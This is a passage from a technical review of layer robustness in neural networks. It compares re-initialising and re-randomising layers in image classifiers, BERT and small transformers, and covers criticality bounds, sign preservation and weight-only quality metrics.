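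Adding up the scores of all modules gives the network's criticality. Chatterji and colleagues derive a bound from a closely related quantity, $\mu'$, for which all modules move back and receive noise at the same time. With $m$ now standing for the number of training examples, the following holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac14\mu' + \log(m/\delta) + \tilde O(1)}{m-1}}$$

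Here $\varepsilon$ is the limit on training error, and $\tilde O(1)$ stands for smaller terms. The bound relies on the authors' unproven conjecture that moving the weights back and adding noise does not, on average, improve a network's test error. It is also too loose to predict an actual error rate. The lowest network criticality they report for CIFAR-10 is 100,000. Using it in place of $\mu'$, with 50,000 training images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, gives a bound of about 81%, not much better than the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes.

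Criticality could still be useful for ranking networks by generalisation error, the gap between test and training error. Chatterji and colleagues compared the two across nine networks trained on CIFAR-10, including residual, VGG and fully connected ones. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Criticality scored 0.55, which means it ordered 28 of the 36 pairs correctly. A PAC-Bayes measure that adds noise around the trained weights, without moving them back towards their initial values, scored 0.42, and the number of weights scored 0.16. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, criticality again scored 0.55, and the best alternative scored 0.33.

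Nine networks are a small sample, and much of the success comes from easy comparisons. The two fully connected networks had by far the largest generalisation errors and highest criticality, so the measure correctly ordered all 14 pairs that matched one of them with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It correctly ordered 14 of the other 22 pairs.

Criticality failed completely to rank networks that differed only in width. Across four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, each twice as wide as the last, the generalisation error fell from 6.27% to 2.88% while criticality rose from 100,000 to 670,000. The ranking was exactly backwards ($\tau = -1$), as it was for every other measure tested. On CIFAR-100 it was mostly backwards ($\tau = -0.66$). Network size may be part of the reason, because the score directly includes the summed squared distance from the initial weights, which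 almost quadrupled from the narrowest network to the widest. A wider network can therefore have a higher total criticality, even though Zhang and colleagues found that the layers of wider networks tolerate re-initialisation better.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* adapted the measure to networks that train on one task and then another, such as ImageNet followed by chest X-rays. It traced the weights back along the optimiser's path as well as the straight line, and started from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one. It also made the noise proportional to the norm of each weight matrix, so that large and small weights receive the same relative disturbance.

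In the pretrained networks, modules closer to the output were more critical, the reverse of the pattern in VGG networks, although the first convolution was critical too. The reversal is less surprising given that the "initial" weights of a pretrained module are the ones it learned on ImageNet. Resetting an early layer restores filters for general features such as edges, which are also useful for X-rays, while resetting a late layer restores features specialised for ImageNet's categories. A small effect in this experiment therefore means that the module did not need the second round of training, but does not show that it would work with random weights.

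### One architecture, fifty training methods

Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns with and without batch normalisation and weight decay, and Chatterji and colleagues found them with two optimisers. Gavrikov and colleagues varied the training much more, across fifty 50-layer residual networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet. They re-randomised each convolution and the final classifier separately. They measured a layer's criticality as the average cosine distance between the class probabilities before and after re-randomising it, expressed as a percentage. A criticality of 0% means that the network's output stays the same.

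No layer was robust under every training method. One convolution in the third stage had an average criticality of only 36%, which suggests it is fairly unimportant in a typical model. But in a model trained with PixMix, which blends training photographs with fractals and other intricate patterns, the same layer's criticality was 95%.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it, raised criticality mainly in the first two stages, and stronger alterations raised it further. The last stage changed little or became slightly less critical. Data augmentation, which trains on modified versions of the images, usually had a weaker effect but consistently raised the criticality of some of the deepest layers. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that these layers respond to shapes, since the same augmentations are known to make networks rely more on shape. Models trained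 with PixMix, one of the augmentation methods, had the highest average criticality of all the models and no robust layers.

Self-supervised methods first train a network without labels. Three of them, DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV, left many robust layers in the last three stages and made early layers slightly more critical. A fourth, SimCLRv2, left no robust layers, so self-supervision alone does not predict the pattern. Modern training recipes, which combine many small improvements and often train for longer, also made early blocks more critical and later ones less so. These recipes produced the most accurate models, with up to 80.34% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.15% for the original method.

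Three layers were critical in all fifty models: the first convolution, the final classifier and the convolution on the residual connection at the start of the first stage. Their position may explain this. All information about the image has to pass through the first convolution and the classifier, and randomising the convolution on the residual connection scrambles the signal that would normally bypass the block. The corresponding convolutions in later stages were often critical too, but this depended more on the training method.

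Networks with higher average criticality across their layers tended to classify less accurately. Across all fifty models, Gavrikov and colleagues found a moderate negative rank correlation of −0.46 between average criticality and ImageNet accuracy. The correlation shrank to −0.17 when the adversarially trained models were excluded. Strong adversarial training raises criticality and also lowers accuracy on normal images, in one case to 54.53%, so these models account for most of the correlation. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that a causal connection between criticality and accuracy is unlikely.

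This result neither confirms nor refutes the link that Chatterji and colleagues found, because they compared different architectures, used re-initialisation instead of fresh draws, and measured the gap between test and training error. They found that low criticality predicts good generalisation, but Gavrikov and colleagues cite their result as evidence that more complex networks generalise better, and see the PixMix models as a possible sign that high criticality is desirable.

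The fifty-model comparison uses only one training run per model, so a difference between two models may reflect chance as well as method. For a few layers, the result also varied greatly between random draws. In addition, the cosine distance depends on how confident the intact network is. When randomisation makes all thousand classes equally likely, the distance is 0.97 for a network that was completely certain before, but only 0.70 for one that gave its first choice a probability of 10% and divided the rest equally among the other classes. Some of the apparent differences in criticality may therefore be differences in confidence.

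Even so, the large gap between 36% and 95%, together with the similar shifts across whole groups of models, makes it unlikely that an architecture has one fixed set of critical layers. Except for the few positions that were critical in every model, a claim about which layers of a 50-layer residual network are critical has to specify how the network was trained. The generalisation bound of Zhang and colleagues requires predicting the robust layers before training, which can't be done from the architecture alone.

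## Why does the choice of random values change the answer?

Re-initialisation and re-randomisation give a layer weights from the same distribution, yet in a digit classifier re-initialising a layer can be almost harmless, while re-randomising it reduces the network to guessing. The difference must therefore come from how the weights relate to the rest of the network. A simple calculation for one linear layer shows this relation.

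### One layer, three replacements

Suppose a layer with no bias or activation function multiplies its input $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, by a trained matrix $W$ to produce $m$ outputs. Replacing $W$ with a random matrix $W'$ changes the output from $Wx$ to $W'x$. We measure the damage by the squared length of the difference, $\lVert Wx - W'x\rVert^2$.

Setting every weight to zero costs $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$, the squared length of everything the layer contributes.

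Re-initialisation resets the trained weights $W$ to $W^0$, their values at checkpoint 0. If $D = W - W^0$ is the total change from training, the reset changes the output $Wx$ by a squared distance of $\lVert Dx\rVert^2$, so this test measures only what training added.

For re-randomisation, the new matrix $R$ has independent entries with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The squared change is

$$\lVert Wx - Rx\rVert^2 = \lVert Wx\rVert^2 - 2\,(Wx)\cdot(Rx) + \lVert Rx\rVert^2 .$$

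Averaged over many draws, the middle term is zero because the entries of $R$ have mean zero. Each of the $m$ entries of $Rx$ has an average square of $s^2\lVert x\rVert^2$, so the average cost is

$$\lVert Wx\rVert^2 + m\,s^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error caused by zeroing the layer. The second is noise that the experimenter adds, and its size depends on the variance of the random values.

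The values in the table are for a layer with $m = n = 512$, $\lVert x\rVert^2 = 512$, $\lVert Wx\rVert^2 = 100$ and $\lVert Dx\rVert^2 = 5$. Both variances are commonly used. The smaller, $1/(3n)$, is the variance of the uniform distribution between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, and the larger, $2/n$, is a standard choice for layers followed by a ReLU.

| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
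| Zero | 100 |
| Re-initialisation | 5 |
| Re-randomisation, variance $1/(3n)$ | 100 + 171 = 271 |
| Re-randomisation, variance $2/n$ | 100 + 1,024 = 1,124 |

In a layer this wide, single draws stay close to the average, with a standard deviation of about 16 for the smaller variance. The example uses round numbers and keeps $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$ fixed to isolate the effect of the variance. In a real layer that training has hardly changed, $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$ is usually close to the noise term, so re-randomising produces about twice the squared error of zeroing.

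The same expansion shows when the two random replacements agree. Re-initialisation costs

$$\lVert Dx\rVert^2 = \lVert Wx\rVert^2 - 2\,(Wx)\cdot(W^0x) + \lVert W^0x\rVert^2 .$$

If $\lVert W^0x\rVert^2$ is close to the average for a random draw, re-randomisation produces a larger average squared change in the layer's output than resetting to the starting weights does. The difference is $2\,(Wx)\cdot(W^0x)$, twice the overlap between the layer's trained output and the output of its starting weights. It is large if the two outputs are still similar, zero if training has turned the output in an unrelated direction, and negligible if the starting weights were tiny compared with the trained ones.

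### Where the calculation stops working

The ReLU activation function never increases the distance between two numbers, so the figures in the table become upper limits after it is applied. It can also erase a difference. For example, a trained value of −3 and a replacement of −1 both become 0.

Later layers matter more, because they respond strongly to some directions of the output and hardly at all to others. Suppose the next layer uses only ten of the 512 directions, and the training change, with its squared length of 5, lies entirely in those ten. Suppose the starting weights account for the other 95 units of $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$, at right angles to the change and spread evenly over all directions. Then only $95 \times 10/512 = 1.9$ of those units reach the next layer, along with only 3.3 of the 171 units of noise. In those ten directions, the squared error is 6.9 for zeroing, 5 for re-initialisation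 and 10.2 for re-randomisation. The error from re-randomisation is now twice that from re-initialisation, instead of 54 times.

Squared change can also mislead when the final measure is accuracy. In a plain ReLU network without biases, rescaling a whole layer leaves the predictions unchanged, so a random matrix ten times as large makes the noise term a hundred times as large without affecting accuracy. The variance of the random values can affect accuracy only if the layer's output is added to something of fixed size, such as a bias or the input carried past the layer by a residual connection.

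### A hundred digit classifiers

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the two tests most thoroughly in networks with four middle layers of the same size as the example, 512 inputs and 512 outputs. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last outputs the ten class scores. The 100 trained networks classified 96.8% of MNIST test images correctly on average. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when one layer received random weights.

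| Layer | Re-initialised | Re-randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Re-initialising the third layer left the network's answer unchanged for 96.2% of the images. Re-randomising it left the answer unchanged for 10.5%, about what chance would produce with ten classes.

We would expect this from the calculation if training left most of the layer's starting output in place. The fourth layer learned to work with the mixture of signals that the third layer's starting weights produced. A fresh draw produces a different mixture, which the fourth layer's weights do not fit. This mismatch can occur even if no information is lost before the ReLU, since a random square matrix is almost always invertible. The 86.6 points therefore show that the later layers depend on the third layer staying roughly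 as it was, but they are poor evidence that the third layer had learned something important.

Even the first layer, by far the most critical under re-initialisation, keeps some useful structure from its starting weights. The networks still classified about 57% of images correctly when those weights were restored, compared with about 10% when the layer was given new random weights.

Accuracy alone understates the harm from re-initialisation. Restoring the third layer to its initial values raised the loss by 0.297, and restoring the fifth raised it by 0.364, although accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The networks mostly predicted the same digit but gave it a lower probability, so training these layers seems to have improved their confidence more than their choice of digit.

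The contrast between the two columns is also unusually strong. In *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant*, an earlier workshop version of the study, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2025) chose this network from those of Zhang and colleagues partly because it had the largest gap between the two tests. Most other networks should show a smaller gap.

### How much of the effect comes from signs?

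Mason-Williams and colleagues looked for a property that a layer's trained weights share with its starting weights but not with newly drawn random ones. They first compared the outputs of the original and altered layers, counting how often a unit was active in one and inactive in the other. Networks with more of these mismatches tended to have lower accuracy, with an average rank correlation of −0.78 across layers. A ReLU unit is active only when its input is positive, so the signs of the weights were an obvious candidate for the shared property.

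To test this, Mason-Williams and colleagues randomly redrew a layer's weights, then kept the new magnitudes but gave each weight the sign it had at checkpoint 0. This brought the layer's output closer to the original and gave higher accuracy than an ordinary fresh draw. They interpret the result using the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks that could be trained alone to full accuracy. They suggest that the starting signs mark out pathways through the network that training largely preserves.

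*Sign Lock-In* (2026) supports one step of this argument, that weights tend to keep their signs during training. A weight can change sign only by passing near zero. The paper proves, under its assumptions about training, that the chance that a new series of sign changes begins falls exponentially as training goes on. Most flips therefore happen early, and later updates mostly change magnitudes. If few signs flip in total, nearly all weights in the trained layer have the same signs as at checkpoint 0.

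However, the result may have a simpler explanation. Copying the signs also brings the new weights closer to the old ones, which would recover some accuracy even if signs had no special role. Two independent draws from a uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$ have a correlation of zero and an average squared difference of $2a^2/3$ per weight. If the second draw copies the signs of the first, the correlation rises to 0.75 and the average squared difference falls to $a^2/6$, a quarter of what it was. In the 512-by-512 example, the average squared distance from the starting output falls from 341 to 85. A suitable control would mix the starting weights with noise until the correlation is also 0.75, which flips about a fifth of the signs. If copying the signs still gave higher accuracy than this mixture, the signs themselves would matter.

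More direct evidence comes from *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), which randomised the connections between layers in networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Two of its randomisations kept each unit's number of connections unchanged, but only one also preserved the learned arrangement of positive and negative weights. Across 100 separately trained networks, accuracy stayed high only when that arrangement was preserved. Preserving the signs also kept accuracy high under heavy pruning. These are small networks on easy tasks, where approximate weights may be good enough.

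Deeper networks seem to need more than the right signs. Frankle and colleagues found that these networks did worse when their weights from early in training were replaced with random values of the same sign, even after further training. The weights were also far from independent of one another after a few hundred updates, and drawing each magnitude independently destroys any pattern among the magnitudes.

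The number of randomised layers may help reconcile the two results. In a linear network with random weights and no residual connections, randomising one layer but keeping its signs leaves an overlap of 0.75 with the original signal. The overlaps of successive layers multiply, so doing the same to five layers leaves 0.24, and to twenty layers 0.003. Keeping the signs could therefore be enough when replacing one layer of a shallow network, but far too little when replacing all the weights of a deep one. Frankle and colleagues' networks had residual connections and continued to train, so this calculation is only a rough guide to them.

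Keeping the rank order of the weights preserves still more. Aizpurua and colleagues found that relative rank is important in language models. They tested single layers of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a compressed 3-billion-weight Llama and the much smaller SmolLM2-135M, mainly altering one MLP matrix in layer 10. But if the matrix's 32 original values are roughly normally distributed, new values drawn with the same mean and variance and assigned in the same order will be close to the originals. A good result with preserved ranks therefore needs the same control for closeness as one with preserved signs.

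### Language models and a vision transformer

The gap between re-initialisation and re-randomisation almost disappears in Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 transformer blocks. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token in a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also re-randomised matrices in GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over all blocks. The first matrices listed compute the queries, keys and values, which an attention head uses to determine how much information to move between tokens and what that information is.

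| Replaced matrix | Pythia-1B, re-initialised | Pythia-1B, re-randomised | GPT-2, re-randomised | GPT-2 Large, re-randomised | Vision transformer, re-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 47.7 | 39.1 | 43.9 | 79.1 |
| Queries, keys and values | 42.2 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 77.8 |
| Attention output | 42.7 | 42.4 | 35.4 | 43.0 | 77.5 |
| First MLP matrix | 33.3 | 32.2 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 52.8 |
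| Second MLP matrix | 41.1 | 41.0 | 35.4 | 42.4 | 71.8 |

The difference between the two tests in Pythia-1B is at most one percentage point and, for every kind of matrix, smaller than the standard error of the averages. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the difference as meaningful, but on these figures the model's starting weights are hardly better than any other random weights.

The two tests agree even on the first MLP matrix, where each causes a drop of about 15 points, so their agreement there can't be explained by both doing little harm. If the linear calculation is a fair guide, the trained output of these matrices overlaps little with the output of their starting weights, either because training changed its direction or because the starting weights were comparatively small. Re-initialisation would then measure nearly all of a matrix's contribution in Pythia-1B, whereas in the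 digit classifiers it measured a small correction to a random starting point.

The averages hide large differences between blocks. For the first MLP matrix of the vision transformer, the standard deviation over 12 blocks and ten draws per block is about 31 percentage points, so hardly any block is close to the average of 52.8%. In Pythia-1B, the corresponding standard deviation is about 12.5 points. Mason-Williams and colleagues write that re-initialisation typically preserves accuracy in that model, yet the average for every kind of matrix is below 42.9%, the minimum for a robust layer if it may lose no more than 10% of the original accuracy. A few badly damaged blocks could pull the average down while most blocks remain robust.

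GPT-2 Large lost less than GPT-2 for every kind of matrix. It has 36 blocks to GPT-2's 12, so one matrix makes up a smaller part of the model. The number of weights alone does not explain the difference, because Pythia-1B has more weights than GPT-2 Large but lost much more.

Other parts of these models are less tolerant of randomisation. Re-randomising GPT-2's position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text, lowered accuracy from 39.1% to 7.3%. In the vision transformer, randomising either the layer that turns image patches into vectors or the final classifier lowered accuracy to less than 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among the thousand classes. All the blocks depend on the initial vectors, and no residual connection bypasses the classifier.

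### How residual connections and normalisation soften the damage

In a layer without a residual connection, a random draw replaces the whole signal with an unrelated one. If the layer is wide, the cosine of the angle between the trained output $Wx$ and the random output $Rx$ is close to zero. A residual connection adds $x$ to both, so the output is $x + Wx$ before randomisation and $x + Rx$ after it. With the numbers from the example, and assuming $Wx$ and $Rx$ are at right angles to $x$ and to each other, the cosine between the two sums is 0.79 for the smaller variance and 0.53 for the larger. Setting the layer's weights to zero gives 0.91.

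Normalisation reduces the damage further. In most current transformers, each attention layer or MLP block reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original. Without learned scales, the rescaled copy of a 512-dimensional vector has a squared length of about 512, however large the stream has become. A random matrix therefore adds noise with the same squared length at any depth, 171 for the smaller variance and 1,024 for the larger. If the stream has grown to a squared length of 10,000, the cosine between the intact and altered streams is 0.99 and 0.95 respectively. The next normalisation removes any change in overall length, but it can't separate the noise from the signal, so very strong noise would still overwhelm the signal.

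*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any single transformer layer except the first hardly raises perplexity, which fits the same reasoning.

The position of a matrix within its block also matters. In all four models in the table, randomising the first MLP matrix did more harm than randomising the second. This is probably because a trained second matrix maps the random signals it receives to directions that later layers use, as in the example with ten important directions. A random second matrix spreads its output over all directions, most of which later layers may not use. The attention matrices show no consistent order, so this can be only part of the explanation.

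A residual connection does not guarantee robustness. Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomised single convolutions in a 34-layer residual network that had 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet when intact. Average accuracy fell to 2.5% when they replaced the first convolution of a block and to 36.4% when they replaced the second. Here, too, the damage is worse when a trained layer in the same block processes the random output. Outdated batch-normalisation statistics could add to the damage.

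### When scale decides which layer looks critical

Because the injected noise depends on the variance of the draw, two layers can swap places in a ranking for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Take two layers of the size in the example, each with a residual connection. Layer A has $\lVert Wx\rVert^2 = 100$ and an initial variance of $2/n$. Layer B has $\lVert Wx\rVert^2 = 400$ and an initial variance of $1/(3n)$. Zeroing produces squared output changes of 100 for A and 400 for B, so B appears four times as critical, but re-randomisation produces 1,124 for A and 571 for B, which makes A appear about twice as critical.

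A norm-matched draw removes this artefact. If a trained matrix stretches $x$ about as much as it stretches other inputs, the noise term equals $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$ and the errors become 200 and 800, which restores the original order. Trained matrices often stretch typical inputs more than others, which makes the noise term smaller than $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$.

Researchers usually choose the initial variance for reasons unrelated to ablation. Nguyen and Salazar (2019), in *Transformers without Tears*, recommend smaller initial weights for transformers that normalise the input of each attention layer and MLP block, because these models can then train at high learning rates without warm-up. A fresh draw from this smaller distribution also adds less noise, so a model trained this way could look more robust to ablation than one with larger initial weights, even if both had learned equally good solutions.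 Some designs multiply each block's output by a learned factor that starts at zero. Resetting both the block and its factor is the same as deleting the block, so no random values reach the rest of the network.

The scale of the weights can distort the ranking even when the network's behaviour is fixed. In a pair of ReLU layers, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, multiplying $W_1$ by any positive number $b$ and dividing $W_2$ by $b$ leaves the output unchanged. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this to prove that several measures of a layer's quality based on the size of its weights can take arbitrarily high or low values in networks that compute the same function.

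The argument also applies to re-randomisation with a fixed variance. Suppose the pair forms a residual block and $b = 10$. A fresh draw for $W_1$ is now multiplied by a second matrix a tenth of its former size, so the random vector that the block adds to its input is a tenth as long. A fresh draw for $W_2$ receives inputs ten times larger, so the added vector is ten times as long. $W_1$ therefore looks more robust and $W_2$ more critical, although the intact network's output has not changed. Re-initialisation avoids the problem only if the experimenter rescales checkpoint 0 in the same way, while a norm-matched draw avoids it automatically.

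### Robust layers as a test of weight-only metrics

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran their experiments to examine the popular idea that one can judge how well a layer is trained from its weights alone, without any data. The metric they study most closely, $\alpha$, comes from Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of trained weight matrices. The metric assumes that the frequency of the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$ (the squared singular values of $W$) falls off roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. Values between 2 and 6 are supposed to indicate a well-trained layer. Higher values are supposed to mean that the layer has learned too little, and lower values that it has memorised its data. Other researchers have since used $\alpha$ to decide how heavily to prune each layer of a language model and to set each layer's learning rate.

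Multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same number changes the measures based on size, but not $\alpha$. Robust layers provide another way to test $\alpha$, because a metric of quality should stay about the same if the network works almost as well after a layer is randomised.

The value of $\alpha$ does not reliably show whether a network remains accurate after some of its weights are randomised. The trained digit classifiers had average $\alpha$ values between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer, but re-initialising the robust layers often moved $\alpha$ far above 6 while accuracy hardly fell. In the vision transformer, the re-randomised query, key and value matrices had an average $\alpha$ of 18.0, but the model still classified 77.8% of images correctly. Conversely, when the researchers randomised the convolutions on the residual connections of the 34-layer network, 43% of the resulting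 $\alpha$ values were in the good range, although average accuracy had dropped to 15.8%.

$\alpha$ also did not separate re-initialised layers from re-randomised ones in the digit classifiers. The starting weights and a fresh draw come from the same distribution, so no metric computed from one matrix alone could reliably tell them apart.

A value of 20 for a re-initialised layer could be defended as correct, because the layer really is untrained. This answers part of the evidence against $\alpha$, but it treats $\alpha$ only as a sign of whether training has changed a layer, which is a much weaker claim than that $\alpha$ measures how much the layer contributes to performance. Even as a sign of training, $\alpha$ is unreliable for small matrices, since 16.6% of 10,000 untrained 512-by-512 layers had a value in the good range.

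Experiments without any replacement support the same conclusion, and they avoid the defender's possible objection that a replacement which raises the loss by 0.3, as in the digit classifiers, does not truly preserve the network's function. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained digit classifiers with singular values fixed so that $\alpha$ stayed between 18 and 20, and these reached 90.2% accuracy. When they fixed all singular values at 1 and trained only the singular vectors, accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 97.5% when everything could change. Training only the singular values gave 37.2%.

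## What changes if the network is trained with the random part in place?

Training after randomisation lets the rest of the network adapt. The experiment then tests whether training can replace a component's learned values or make them unnecessary, whereas tests without retraining show whether the trained network uses those values.

The two answers can differ even in the two-unit example from the first section. There, a random layer turned (3, 1) into (0, 3.6) and (1, 3) into (2.1, 2.0), so the network misclassified both inputs. If the last layer is trained with the random layer in place, it only has to reverse its rule and choose class A when the second number is larger. The network then classifies both inputs correctly with the same random layer.

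Researchers use two designs. In partial re-initialisation, they randomise some layers of a pretrained model and then fine-tune the whole model on a new task. In the frozen random component design, one part of the network keeps its initial random weights while the rest trains.

### Randomising BERT before fine-tuning

*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (Tamkin, Singh and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of partial re-initialisation in language models. The researchers used BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 110 million weights, which is small by current standards. They kept the word embeddings and the first $k$ layers, gave every later layer new random weights from BERT's initial distribution, and fine-tuned the whole model. They did this for every $k$ from 0 to 12 on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a paragraph answers a question,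 and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

How much a pretrained layer helped depended heavily on the number of fine-tuning examples, which was 500, 5,000 or 50,000 (the grammar task has too few for the largest size). With more data, the early layers usually provided more of the improvement, and the only exception was the film reviews with 500 examples. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a large dataset lets the network learn substitutes for its middle and later layers, while a small one leaves it dependent on what those layers already do. Longer training made little difference with 5,000 examples, and a learning rate five times higher for the random layers did not help.

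They compared these results with probing, which leaves BERT unchanged and trains a simple classifier on a layer's activations to test what information can easily be read from them. For the first six layers, probes did little better than chance on all three tasks. Yet keeping those layers and randomising the rest gave much higher accuracy after fine-tuning than randomising everything. A layer can therefore be a useful starting point for learning a task even if the answer can't yet be read from its output. The two methods agreed better with 500 examples, perhaps because fine-tuning on so little data changes the model less.

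Tamkin and colleagues also randomised three consecutive layers at a time, or kept three and randomised the other nine, to separate the effect of the layers' position from that of their number. With 5,000 examples, nearly all the benefit for the question task came from the first four layers. Randomising the middle layers especially hurt performance on film reviews, while the effects on grammar were more evenly spread across the layers.

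Randomising one layer at a time had little effect, except for the first layer on the grammar task. The layers may contain redundant information, or the trained layers on either side of a random one may guide what it learns, since they determine its input and which outputs are useful. Because BERT has residual connections, fine-tuning could also produce a model that makes little use of the random layer. The final accuracy is not enough to tell which of these happened.

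Most of the benefit of pretraining depends on how the layers fit together, and well-scaled weights that are easy to train can explain only a small part of it. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by shuffling the order of BERT's layers before fine-tuning, which leaves every weight matrix intact. On average, the shuffled models did little better than a model with random layers. An order that worked relatively well for one task also tended to work well for the others, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 over ten orders.

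### The same layers tested in another language

The choice of test data can matter even more than the amount of training data. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) randomised pairs of layers in multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They fine-tuned the model on a task in one language, then tested it in that language and in others for which it had seen no examples of the task.

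The table shows the change in score after randomising each pair of layers. Parsing means working out which words in a sentence depend on which others, and name recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations. The scores for other languages are averages, and every score is the mean of five runs.

| Task and training language | Tested in | Intact score | Layers 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 |
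|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, English | English | 88.98 | −0.96 | −0.66 | −0.93 | −0.55 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| Parsing, English | other languages | 53.23 | −15.77 | −6.51 | −3.39 | −1.47 | +0.29 | +1.00 |
| Name recognition, Arabic | Arabic | 87.97 | −2.37 | −2.11 | −0.96 | −0.39 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Name recognition, Arabic | other languages | 65.59 | −16.10 | −8.42 | −3.73 | −1.40 | −0.25 | +0.67 |

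Randomising the first two layers lowers parsing scores by less than one point in English but by almost 16 points, or 30% of the intact score, in other languages. Testing only English would make these layers seem almost dispensable.

A likely reason is that the model can relearn how to process English from English training examples, but can't learn from them how English corresponds to, say, Hindi. Muller and colleagues found support for this when they measured how similar the model's activations were for the same sentences in English and Russian. In the fine-tuned models, the similarity rose up to layer 5 and then declined. When they randomised the lower layers before fine-tuning, the similarity no longer followed this pattern.

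Muller and colleagues also tested the English parser on other kinds of English, because any unfamiliar text might have caused the same losses. Randomising the first two layers lowered the parser's score by 0.91 points on literature and 1.97 on text written by internet users. It lowered the score by 5.82 points on French translations of the original English test sentences, compared with 1.41 on the English originals. The translations had the same content as the originals, so most of the extra loss must come from the change of language.

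A small drop in performance after fine-tuning therefore shows only that the training data was enough to make up for the missing trained weights on that test. There is stronger evidence that the trained weights in the last two layers matter little, since randomising them did little harm in any of the languages and slightly improved parsing in the unseen ones.

### Freezing random weights from the start

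A random layer that trains with the rest of the model may not stay random for long. Freezing the layer prevents this. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers with some layers frozen at their starting weights, and Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, did the same with parts of small transformers.

They compared a fully trained transformer with three variants:

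- *Frozen queries and keys.* The query and key matrices, which set how strongly tokens attend to one another, keep their initial random values. The value matrices still train, as do the MLP blocks and embeddings.
- *Frozen MLPs.* All the matrices in the MLP blocks stay random, and everything else trains.
- *Fixed random mixing.* Each position keeps its own vector and adds a random mixture of the vectors in the sequence. The proportions are the same for every input and never change, but all the other weights train.

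Some of the tasks are artificial. In retrieval, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one symbol. The multi-step version chains several such look-ups. In memorisation, the model must store 262,144 arbitrary associations in its weights. The first six rows of the table give accuracy, and the last two give the average loss per token, where lower is better. Dashes mark rows for which the main comparison has no frozen-MLP scores.

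| Task | Fully trained | Frozen MLPs | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.8% | – | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | – | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Memorisation | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
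| Wikipedia text, loss | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text, loss | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The difference between the last two columns shows that "random attention" can mean very different things. The strength with which token $i$ attends to token $j$ depends on

$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_j,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the tokens' vectors. Freezing the matrices does not freeze the attention pattern, because training can still change the vectors. With frozen queries and keys, the model solved retrieval by forming an induction head, a well-known two-step mechanism in trained transformers. One head attends from each token to the one before it, and a head in the next layer uses this information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. Fixed mixing cannot do this, since the model has to look in a different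 place for each input.

Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with frozen random queries and keys, followed by an MLP block, can approximate, over a bounded range of inputs, any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. Suitable values for the other weights therefore exist, but training may not find them, and the layer may need to be impractically large.

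They describe frozen queries and keys as competitive on language modelling. Freezing them raises the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.29, which makes perplexity about 34% higher ($e^{0.29} \approx 1.34$). On educational web text, perplexity is about 12% higher. A model can thus do reasonably well at language modelling without learned queries and keys, though learning them clearly helps.

Freezing the MLPs reduces memorisation the most. This is partly because the frozen-MLP model has only half as many trainable weights as the full model. But it also stores only 1.13 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.98 for the full model and 2.25 for the model with frozen queries and keys. Dong and colleagues conclude from this that the MLPs do most of the memorising, with help from attention.

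### Training only the embeddings and the output layer

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every attention layer and MLP block and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the output layer.

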